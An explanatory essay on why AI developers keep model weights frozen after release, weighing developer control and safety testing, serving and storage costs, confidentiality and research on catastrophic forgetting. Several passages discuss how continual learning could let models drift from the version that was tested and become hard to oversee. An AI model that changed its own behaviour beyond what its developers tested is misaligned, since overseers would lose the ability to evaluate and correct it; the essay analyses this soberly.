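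Open models are a bigger problem for the control explanation, because anyone who downloads one can let it learn from every conversation without asking its developer. Yet the model that edited its own weights, which The Rio Times describes as freely downloadable, made only a modest gain. A desire for control may well be one reason large companies would hesitate to release a working method, but it can't explain why people who don't worry about control have not produced an obvious success.

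### Benefits and motives

Freezing may have helped safety testing without having been adopted for that purpose. Similarly, scholars can cite a printed book by page number because every copy of an edition has the same text on the same page, but printers did not adopt fixed type for that reason. The history gives this view some support. A model's weights stay fixed in use unless someone builds a system to change them. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting, in tiny toy networks, more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, so they had a technical reason to keep training apart from use long before there were chatbots to test.

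The safety practices that now depend on fixed weights are much newer than freezing itself. Chan cites a 2018 paper for model cards and a 2017 paper for reinforcement learning from human feedback. These practices can't explain why developers began freezing models. They could still explain why developers continue to do so, since people often keep a practice for reasons unrelated to why it began. But because freezing is the default, a frozen model doesn't show whether its developer considered continual learning and rejected it or never gave it much thought.

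Developers also research continual learning, which suggests they have not firmly decided never to use it. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method they call sleep. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes how it works. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. It then stops taking input, moves that information into previously dormant weights, and clears the short-term components for reuse. Finally, it generates practice examples that mix different subjects, filters them, and trains on those that pass.

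According to Search Engine Journal, the method keeps the model's architecture fixed and follows training rules that people have set. The trade publication's main worry is that, if Google adopted the design, its models' knowledge would change on a schedule that outsiders could not see. But the sleeping phase would give Google a convenient time to test the new weights before deploying them. A company that wanted its models to learn but wanted to approve every change might choose this kind of design. Google's research is therefore evidence against a decision to keep models frozen permanently, but it is compatible with a wish to control updates.

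A company's formal documents might reveal more about its motives than its research or an interview. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. Nearly a third of its 335 pages deal with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, which suggests that it values having time to test before release. But the warning is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, not about models that learn from their users.

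None of the ten main points Zvi takes from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* is about frozen weights or continual learning. This omission proves little, because a list of risks is an unlikely place to explain a practice that makes a product more predictable, and Zvi thinks the filing as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

Zvi also describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic evidently wants its AI to improve very fast, though it could still freeze and test each new model. Zvi reports that Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does the same. Anthropic would probably take a similar view of giving up continual learning if that put it at a disadvantage. Amodei, after all, raised the idea in connection with treaties.

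A developer that held back a working method and gave control as the reason would be much better evidence of motive than Amodei's "maybe". *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses the hope that AI companies will not publicly release models that can drift without limit from the version they tested, but it calls the pressures on those companies complicated and treats the matter as unsettled.

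Even a clear refusal might rest on a technical problem. Chan thinks the loss of reliable testing could impede the deployment of models that learn. She also suggests that researchers could avoid this difficulty by solving continual learning in a way that preserved a model's alignment along with its other abilities. A developer that froze its models only because nobody could yet do this would be choosing to freeze them for control, but would have no reason to keep doing so once the method existed. A treaty of the kind Amodei had in mind could keep continual learning switched off even then.

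## The case that changing the weights is not worth the cost

A developer might also leave a model's weights alone because changing them would cost more than it would earn. On this view, long context windows, stored notes and a new release every few months already give customers most of the benefits of continual learning. Someone can hold this view and still think that weight updates are possible and safe.

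### Amodei's two substitutes

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Douthat he doubted that AI needs continual learning, and he explained why at length to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked when a model would be as good as one of his video editors is after six months on the job. Amodei replied that a capable enough model could look through the old interviews, the history of edits and the reactions on Twitter, question Patel and his staff, and then do the work. He thought unreliable computer use was one of the main obstacles. By his recollection, scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

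Amodei relies on two kinds of learning that developers already have. Before a model starts a job, broad training gives it far wider knowledge than any person has. It then picks up the particulars of the job from its context window. He pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words, though he called learning from context a little weaker and shorter-term than what people do at work. He said the two together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He wasn't sure of that, but he was confident that they could generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

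Amodei also answered Patel's argument that laboratories would not pay for so many practice environments if their models could learn on the job. Speaking only for Anthropic, he said the aim is not to teach each skill separately. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects a wide range of practice tasks to help reinforcement learning generalise in the same way. If he is right, laboratories would want these environments even if their models learned well on the job, so their spending is weaker evidence than Patel supposed that models lack this ability.

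Amodei's best example is programming. He said that the model's unfamiliarity with users' code is not one of the main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code itself is a written record of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei took this as a concession, because if reading the code is enough, the model has learned in its context window what takes a new programmer six months.

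Patel also doubted that AI coding tools help as much as their users think. He cited a study in which experienced developers thought AI had made them faster, although it had made them about 20% less productive. Amodei said the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%. Anthropic has a reason to overstate the benefit because it sells the tool, but its own work would suffer if it misjudged how much the tool helps.

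Amodei said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, so the company evidently expects some benefit. But if developers can earn most of the money without it, they have less reason to hurry, so the lack of a product is weaker evidence that they can't build one.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, is more dismissive. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's 2025 essay, he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but as a new type of AI rather than a refinement of today's language models. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that distracts clever people from other work. Lambert, who already counts existing models as AGI, is asking whether the lack of continual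 learning holds back progress, while Patel is asking when a model could replace his editors. Both could be right, because AI could keep progressing just as fast for years without being able to replace them.

### Notes that outlast a model

HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on LessWrong, describes how notes and releases could work together. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as the company's preference for communicating in German. These stay in the context window for every later task. The model also saves detailed documentation to disk and looks it up when necessary. When the developer releases a better model, the new one inherits both the memories and the documentation, and starts by improving and compressing them.

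HunterJay uses invented figures to show how much room this leaves. If half of a million-token context window is reserved for the current task, 500,000 tokens remain for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each one would fill that space in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, it would have 500 days. Either way, a new model might be released before the space runs out, perhaps with a larger window.

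The post admits that notes don't work very well yet. To write a good one, a model must identify information that a fresh copy of itself would lack and predict how that copy will respond. Models can also misuse the notes they have. HunterJay found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note unrelated to the conversation.

He suggests training models to write and use notes better. One copy would do a task and write notes, other copies would attempt further tasks with those notes, and the reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for length. About a tenth of the further tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model would learn when to ignore its notes. He has not tried this. In *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), Letta, which sells software for agents with memory, also favours notes as the main method.

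Even in HunterJay's scheme, the weights change with each release. He thinks notes can give a model information but cannot make it more intelligent, so gains in intelligence have to wait for the next model. A reader of the post suggests that releases could pass on information too, since the next model may know a company's documentation from the start if the company publishes it where AI developers collect training text. In a footnote, HunterJay imagines the gap between releases shrinking from 50 days to a day or an hour, and concludes that this would be functionally identical to continual learning. His disagreement with Patel is therefore partly about how often the weights need to change.

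### What separate weights would cost

Whether changing the weights more often is worth the cost depends on how many people share the result. To produce each token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to its processors. For a single user, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so providers process many users' requests in a batch. The chip can then read the weights once for everyone in the batch, but only if they all use the same weights.

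Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights of 1 byte each, or 1 terabyte in total. With 100 users in a batch, the chips read 1 terabyte to produce 100 tokens, or 10 gigabytes per token. If each user had a separate copy, the chips would read 100 terabytes to produce the same 100 tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers these figures, but separate copies would still lose the benefit of sharing. Storage would also be a problem, since a million full copies would take up 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes.

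Adapters are much cheaper to store and run than full copies. One with 0.1% as many weights as the model, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes, so a million take up 2 petabytes, a five-hundredth of the space a million full copies would need. Software can run the whole batch through the shared weights and add each user's adjustments separately. For 100 users with different adapters, the chips read the shared terabyte once and another 200 gigabytes of adapters, about 20% more than without adapters. The provider can keep the other adapters in cheaper storage until someone needs them. HunterJay wonders what would happen to the savings from batching if every customer had a separate version of the model. With adapters of this size, most of the savings would remain.

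Adapters may also be getting quicker to make. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, points to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network, trained to predict what fine-tuning would produce, to generate an adapter without a new training run.

Notes also take up memory when the model runs. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in its context window so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it writes a new one. Amodei named storing these results, in what is called the KV cache, as one of the engineering problems that make long contexts difficult to offer. O'Neill and Partridge write in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that the cache grows in proportion to the context and soon takes up more memory than the weights.

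If the cache needs 100 kilobytes per token, HunterJay's 500,000 tokens of memories take up 50 gigabytes, as much as 25 of the adapters described above. Twenty customers with that many memories would need as much space as the entire model. Documentation on disk takes up no space in the cache until the model reads it, which is a good reason to keep the memories short. O'Neill and Partridge conclude that a model that learns continuously has to move knowledge from its context into its weights, and that this becomes affordable if each model specialises. That conclusion suits their employer, Baseten, which makes money by running customers' models. Still, judging by this arithmetic, cost seems to be a strong objection to giving everyone a full copy of the model but a weak one to adapters, at least for customers with a lot to remember.

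The cost of training is harder to estimate. HunterJay thinks a day's or even a month's record of someone's work is too little data to teach a model new things reliably. If so, the customer would pay for an adapter that had learned very little, even if it was cheap to serve.

### Confidentiality and new releases

Suppose two law firms advising opposite sides in a merger use the same model. If the model learned from both firms' documents by updating shared weights, a lawyer at one firm might be able to get it to reveal the highest price the other firm's client would pay. If the information were saved as notes instead, the software could check who is asking before putting any of it into the context window, which it can't do for a fact in the weights because every request uses them.

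Separate adapters would keep the two firms' data apart, but the same problem would arise within each firm. An adapter trained on both a firm's contracts and its partners' pay could reveal that pay to a trainee. The firm could have an adapter for each team, but it would then have to train more adapters and decide who may use which.

HunterJay describes another possible design, in which the model keeps new information in a short-term store and every hour only the relevant lessons go into the weights. But a person or program would have to separate a useful lesson about negotiating from the price a particular client had in mind. A developer that trains on users' chats for its next release has a similar problem but has weeks or months to filter them.

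An adapter trained for one model may also do nothing useful on the next release, because the new model has different weights, even if its tables are the same size. The customer can stay on the old model or train a new adapter. Retraining requires the provider to keep the original examples, which is awkward if it has promised to delete them, and the cost recurs with every release. If releases come every two months, a million customers who each have one adapter need six million training runs a year.

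Some customers wouldn't bother, because a better general model might do their work better without an adapter than the old model did with one. Notes are much easier to carry over because one model can read another's, as in the Memory Company's experiment. However, Kimi's behavior suggests that notes may not work equally well with every model.

Some startups are nevertheless trying to change the weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe their plan to put a team's knowledge directly into a model, so that it knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. Sequoia calls the premise contrarian.

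### What a context window cannot hold

Engram's bet makes most sense if a company's knowledge won't fit into notes. Patel told Amodei that he didn't know how many jobs besides programming have a written record to draw on. A history of edits shows what a video editor cut but seldom why, and Patel can explain his taste to a model only as far as he can put it into words. The model could keep its own notes on which clips did well. Those might be enough for some of the job, but they would not be enough for the parts that, like playing the saxophone, can't be learned from written instructions.

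Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks some knowledge is useless in a context window even if it is all written down. In the discussion below his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a developer who removes linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from a model's training text, then puts linear algebra textbooks into the context window. Byrnes predicts the model could not answer tricky questions that went beyond the books.

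Byrnes reasons that the ideas in linear algebra depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without knowing something about matrices and how to multiply them. A student who studies the subject for weeks changes her brain as she goes, so a sentence that baffled her at first eventually makes sense. The model's weights don't change. For each new token, it passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it, which limits how many new ideas the model can build on one another in one pass. Byrnes doesn't think the model can escape this limit by writing notes to itself, because the notes are more text that it has to understand from scratch on the next pass.

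A commenter replied that writing does get around the limit, because a model that has worked out what a matrix is can write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text. On later passes, its early layers can take in that explanation quickly, leaving the rest free for the next idea. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at writing such explanations, but said reinforcement learning could teach them to do it. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could teach eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen any linear algebra. The commenter still thought such a text might exist for a near-future model.

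Nobody had tried this experiment when Byrnes described it, but *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar one. Talkie is a 13-billion-weight model trained on English text published before 1931, though some later text slipped through. The researchers showed a series of such models a few functions in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, although they slowly improved with scale.

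Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model had seen a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That took some grasp of what it means to reverse a process, but not a series of new ideas that build on each other, so the result fits Byrnes's prediction. Levine and colleagues were not testing his claim, and their result supports it only weakly, because talkie is tiny by commercial standards and a handful of examples teaches less than a textbook.

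Even if Byrnes is right, most office work doesn't require anyone to learn a new branch of mathematics. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require this, because AI research draws on fields that are already well developed. Byrnes's argument matters most for original research and for companies whose internal systems are unlike anything public. He believes that models fail on odd private codebases with many interconnected parts, whereas Amodei says he rarely hears that complaint, and neither gives figures.

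### How well the substitutes work

Researchers have begun to measure how much models gain from notes and long contexts. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels. It can make up to 15 lookups per question, and it scores higher the fewer it makes. A model that remembers what the labels mean should need fewer lookups as it goes on. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

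To separate learning from ability, they ran each system both with its past experience and without it, and calculated the gain:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

If a system scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain would be 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The best result, a gain of 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history kept in its context window. When the same model had to keep its own notes instead, the gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, gained only 8.6% and cost more than any other, at $62.80 for a full run. The researchers often saw models keep early conclusions that feedback had shown to be wrong.

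These results support Amodei more than HunterJay. Long contexts helped more than most of the systems designed to condense them, but a job that lasts months will not fit into a context window, so some condensing is unavoidable. HunterJay could fairly reply that nobody had trained these models to write notes the way he recommends. The results also do not contradict the Memory Company's more favourable ones, because that company compared its notes only with having no notes, while Asawa and colleagues also compared notes with the full history.

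*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 jobs from 89 professional roles. Each job has five levels, and the later levels draw on the model's earlier work. The weights stayed frozen, but the systems could carry forward notes and reusable skills. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 33.17%.

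It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is a failure to learn. A system has to pass each level to reach the next, so one that lacks the skill for level two never reaches the last three, however good its notes are. Detailed feedback and a second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but correcting a piece of work is easier than applying the lesson to a different one. An older test, *MemoryBench* (2025), also found that existing memory systems made poor use of feedback. That feedback came from a language model playing the user, which the paper warns may have biased the results.

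None of the systems in the two 2026 tests changed its weights, so the scores show that the substitutes could be much better, but not that weight updates would make up the difference. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, recommends combining weight updates with the substitutes. It argues that catastrophic forgetting remains a problem because the field has long concentrated on updating a single model's weights.

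## Whether current methods can add knowledge without erasing old abilities

Developers have a good technical reason to leave a released model's weights alone if catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on new material, is still a serious problem. If they can already prevent it, the obstacle is smaller than Patel and Sutskever make it sound, and control or cost must explain more of why developers freeze the weights. Researchers have several methods for limiting forgetting, and some work well on small models over short sequences of updates. The size of the technical obstacle depends largely on how far those results carry over to the models that companies sell.

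### Why new training damages old abilities

A hypothetical network has only two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. It has already learned to give the correct output, 2, for the input (1, 1). A developer now trains it to output 3 for a new input, (1, 0). Because the second input number is 0, the second weight doesn't affect the new output, so training leaves that weight unchanged and raises the first from 1 to 3. The network now gives the correct output for the new input, but its output for the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

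The network could answer both questions correctly with weights of 3 and −1, but nothing in the new question shows that the second weight needs to change. Large models have the same difficulty with billions of weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) attributes forgetting to training the same set of weights throughout a model's life, which causes interference unless the developer trains for every task at the same time.

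However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and the researchers doubted that so much knowledge could vanish so fast.

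To check whether the model had lost the old facts, the researchers took copies of it from different points in the run, retrained each copy briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. A copy that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and even the final one scored 96%. The model still held the facts but had stopped applying them to the old questions, which the researchers call spurious forgetting. They saw a similar effect when they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on eight real tasks in turn. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then recovered while it was learning a different task.

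This is encouraging for a developer who tests a new checkpoint before releasing it, because retraining may restore what seems lost. It helps much less when an update goes live without testing, since the user gets a wrong answer whether the model has lost the knowledge or just can't retrieve it. The developer also has to notice which ability has suffered and have suitable examples for repairing it, and half of the old questions is a generous supply.

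Unlike forgetting, which damages old abilities, loss of plasticity makes a network worse at learning anything new. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues trained networks on very long sequences of tasks and found that, with standard methods, the networks gradually became no better at learning than a network with very few layers. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. The model in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had forgotten without losing plasticity, since it answered 99.9% of the questions about the new people correctly. Most experiments on language models involve too few updates to rule out a slow loss of plasticity.

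### Protecting important weights

One remedy is to discourage training from changing the weights that matter most to old tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance from how strongly the model's outputs on the old task respond to a small change in it. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight grows with the weight's importance and its distance from its old value.

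Suppose a model has two weights, both 0 after the old task, with importances of 10 and 0.1 for that task. The new-task loss is half the squared distance from the point (1, 1), so it starts at 1. Training without a penalty moves the weights to (1, 1). The new-task loss falls to 0, but the old-task loss rises by ½ × (10 + 0.1) = 5.05, if the penalty is an accurate estimate of that rise.

With λ = 1, the best value for each weight is 1 ÷ (1 + Fᵢ), which gives about (0.09, 0.91). The important weight hardly moves, and the unimportant one moves most of the way to 1. The old-task loss rises by just 0.083, but the new-task loss falls only from 1 to 0.42. If the developer weakens the penalty to λ = 0.1, the weights settle at about (0.5, 0.99). The new-task loss then falls to 0.125, but the old-task loss rises by 1.30. The developer can choose how to balance the two losses but can't minimize both,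 because the two tasks need different values for the same weight.

Elastic weight consolidation also fails if its estimates of importance are wrong. Zheng and colleagues tried it on their invented people. After ordinary training, the model could answer 11% of the old questions, and with elastic weight consolidation it could answer 13%. When they made the penalty ten times stronger, accuracy fell to 9% on the old questions and from 99.9% to 94% on the new ones. They found that most of the damage began in the model's bottom layers, which process the text first, and that the importance estimates had not singled out these layers.

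Freezing those layers worked better. The model kept 44% of its old accuracy when its bottom seven layers were frozen and training stopped as soon as it had learned the new questions. On the eight real tasks, freezing three layers raised the average final score from 47.4% to 53.2%. But the right number of layers depends on how much the model has to learn. When a model with 410 million weights was tested on entirely new facts, freezing two layers after the first task raised the final score from 36% to 42%, while freezing six from the start lowered it to 30%.

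### Rehearsing old data

The simplest fix for forgetting in the two-weight network is to put the old question back into the training data, a method researchers call replay. Lowering the second weight then reduces the training error, so training can reach the values 3 and −1. A survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), describes access to past data during training as currently the most reliable way to reduce forgetting.

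Zheng and colleagues' results support this. When they kept 20% of the old questions in the training mix, the model answered 77% of the old questions correctly, far more than with any other method they tried, and it learned the new ones just as well. Keeping 50% raised the score on old questions to only 81%.

Even a modest sample of old data becomes large if the model never stops learning. Suppose a developer collects the same amount of new data every month and rehearses 20% of everything from earlier months. In the twelfth month, the model has to rehearse 2.2 months' worth of old data on top of learning the new month's. After five years, that rises to nearly 12 months' worth. Lin and colleagues object to replay for this reason and because modern models go through many stages of training. The rehearsal data has to preserve both what the model learned in pretraining and its later training in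 following instructions.

Replay also requires access to the old training data. The developer of a commercial model has that data, but a company that downloads an open model often doesn't.

A model could write its own rehearsal material instead. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having a model produce 24,000 imitations of the old questions and answers. Fewer than a fifth passed checks for format, repetition and agreement with the real data, and the model kept only 19% accuracy on the old task. A larger model would presumably write better imitations. Google's sleep method depends on something similar.

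A developer can update an existing model by continuing to train it on new data mixed with some older data, a method called replay. Transformer's article on continual learning claims that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already knows in order to update it, but a reader correctly objected in the comments that replay avoids this. Replay therefore weakens the technical case for leaving a model unchanged between major releases. It suits a developer with an archive of older data and a few weeks to spare, but is much less suitable for a model that has to learn from a single conversation as soon as it ends.

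### Adding weights instead of changing them

Adapters leave the model's original weights unchanged, but the model may still do worse at old tasks while an adapter is attached. If the provider keeps training the same adapter, new training can also overwrite what the adapter learned earlier.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, in which a 7-billion-weight model reads a passage and writes a list of facts that follow from it. The software then trains a LoRA adapter on the list. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model which lists worked best, rewarding a list when the model trained on it correctly answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

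Before any training on a passage, the model answered 32.7% of such questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, but training on the model's own lists raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with lists from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The researchers then trained it on eight passages in a row and tested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but never collapsed. They had not trained it to retain what it learned, so this was only a baseline. They also tested only the earlier passages, so the result doesn't show whether the model's general abilities changed.

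*STABLE* (2025) builds on SEAL by testing how much forgetting each proposed edit would cause, then rejecting or scaling down any edit that would cause too much. This limits forgetting, but a strict test may also reject edits that would have taught the model something useful.

Another approach is to have different tasks change the weights in different directions, or subspaces. In the two-weight network, raising the first weight and lowering the second by the same amount never changes the answer to the old question. If training can move the weights only in that direction, they reach 3 and −1 without the network seeing the old question again. A large model has far more such directions, but the developer has to work out which ones are safe for every ability worth keeping. When Zheng and colleagues tried to steer training away from the direction that had caused the early damage, the old score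 reached only 13%, because that direction varied too much from one run to the next.

*CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights frozen and trains small corrections to the network's intermediate results. Similar tasks share a correction, and a penalty during training on each new task keeps behaviour close to what the shared correction already produces. Each task also gets its own small correction in the deepest layers, and later tasks can't overwrite it. The paper reports less forgetting than with strong LoRA-based methods across several benchmarks and model sizes.

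This suits a company that adds one well-defined task at a time. But ordinary conversations aren't sorted into tasks, so software would have to decide where each task begins and ends. Small additions also hold only a limited amount of new knowledge. Transformer compares an adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

### Training on the model's own outputs

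The methods so far restrict which weights change or reuse old data. Newer research finds that the source of the new training examples matters a great deal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates answers from elsewhere. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested the language models on six general benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, and the loss was worst when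 the new task was mathematics.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. Before training, the model gives one of them 30% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and it is wrong the remaining 60%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer tends to keep the balance between the two and moves their shares to 75% and 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that happen to use only the rarer answer moves them to 0% and 100%. Both models are now always right, but the one trained by imitation has changed its behaviour much more. Researchers measure such changes with the KL divergence, which for old probabilities p and new probabilities q is:

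D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

It comes to 0.92 for reinforcement learning in this example and 2.30 for imitation.

In a toy network that classified images, the size of this change accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, or 96% when calculated in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one. The importance-weighted change that elastic weight consolidation tries to limit accounted for 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. The researchers could measure the divergence on the new task alone, which is useful because nobody can test a large model on everything it has learned.

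They also checked whether reinforcement learning has some other advantage. They worked out which set of correct answers was closest to the toy network's existing behaviour and used supervised fine-tuning to train the network on that set. It forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning, so the small change in behaviour seems to protect old abilities, rather than the training algorithm. The researchers say they don't know why a larger change does more damage, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

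Reinforcement learning needs some way to score answers, which many jobs lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of good work instead. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question together with an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each word towards the teacher's. The training is on-policy because the student trains on its own outputs. On a test of using software tools, the 7-billion-weight model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and 100% with one in its context window, so the student had something to learn from the teacher.

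The researchers used self-distillation to teach one model three skills in sequence. It improved at each while keeping the earlier ones and its general abilities. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance at each skill began to fall once training moved on to the next. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. Under strict marking, it scored 89% after self-distillation, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after training on articles about the disasters. After self-distillation, it also scored 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid.

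A frozen model with the right article in its context window did slightly better, at 91% and 100%. So for looking up facts, one of the best results from changing the weights only roughly matched the substitute Amodei relies on, though the software in this comparison always found the right article, which a real product would not. Self-distillation also needed about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and took about four times as long, and the model still lost some of its old abilities. The student also picked up habits that made no sense without the teacher's extra text, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. The researchers fixed this by ignoring the first few words during training.

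*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a modified version of self-distillation on an 8-billion-weight model, training it on 500 examples each from tool use, finance and biology, in that order. Of the eight methods compared, only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Something like forgetting also affected a method that rewrote the model's instructions instead of its weights. It gained almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

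The same paper tested whether a model could update facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and leave its other knowledge intact. Distillation methods, including self-distillation, struggled with this, a problem the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning handled the changes best, although errors in the reward easily disrupted it. A method that protects old knowledge by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour seems likely to protect old mistakes too, which would be a problem for a model that has to drop outdated beliefs as it learns after deployment.

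### A separate memory that learns quickly

People can remember a conversation from this morning without forgetting grammar. Transformer attributes this to a division of labour in the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes more gradually. Several research groups have tried to build a similar division into models.

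Lin and colleagues replaced one layer in the middle of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million memory slots, each holding 1,024 weights. The model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token. That alone didn't prevent forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing them harms everything that depends on them. So the researchers gave each slot a score:

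score = (slot's share of lookups for the new fact) × ln[(1,000 + 1) ÷ (number of background batches using the slot + 1)]

The background batches are 1,000 samples of ordinary web text. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups for the new fact scores 0 if it also appears in all 1,000 samples, while a slot that receives 1% scores about 0.046 if it appears in only nine. The researchers trained only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step, or 0.05% of the table.

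"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" reports an experiment in which a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and was then tested on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after training all the weights and by 71% after training with LoRA, but by only 11% after training only selected memory slots. With the selected slots, the model also learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other two methods. In another test, the model read 1,824 short pieces of text in sequence, and training only the selected slots again led it to learn as much while forgetting far less.

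The comparison slightly favors the new method because each method used the training procedure that suited it best. When the researchers used the same procedure for all of them, the selected slots still caused less forgetting, but by a smaller margin. Trivia is also an easy case, since software could look the facts up. Lin and colleagues say they ultimately want models to become better programmers through experience, which this experiment did not test. Lin has since co-founded Engram.

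*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory slots to models that have already finished pretraining, so developers can use this method without building a new model from the start, a requirement that might have made them hesitate. It reports that the models learned quickly and forgot very little, whereas training all the weights taught them little and badly damaged their ability to solve school-level maths problems.

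In Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, the fast memory is a small module beside the frozen core. When an input is surprising, the module changes its weights to better predict that input next time. These changes can't overwrite the core, but they can overwrite each other inside the module. Nested Learning instead spreads fast and slow learning across the network's layers. According to Transformer, Nested Learning's small test model, HOPE, beat standard models on several benchmarks and retained memories better, but Google did not test whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu warned that models with several learning systems can become hard to control because nobody can tell which system caused a mistake.

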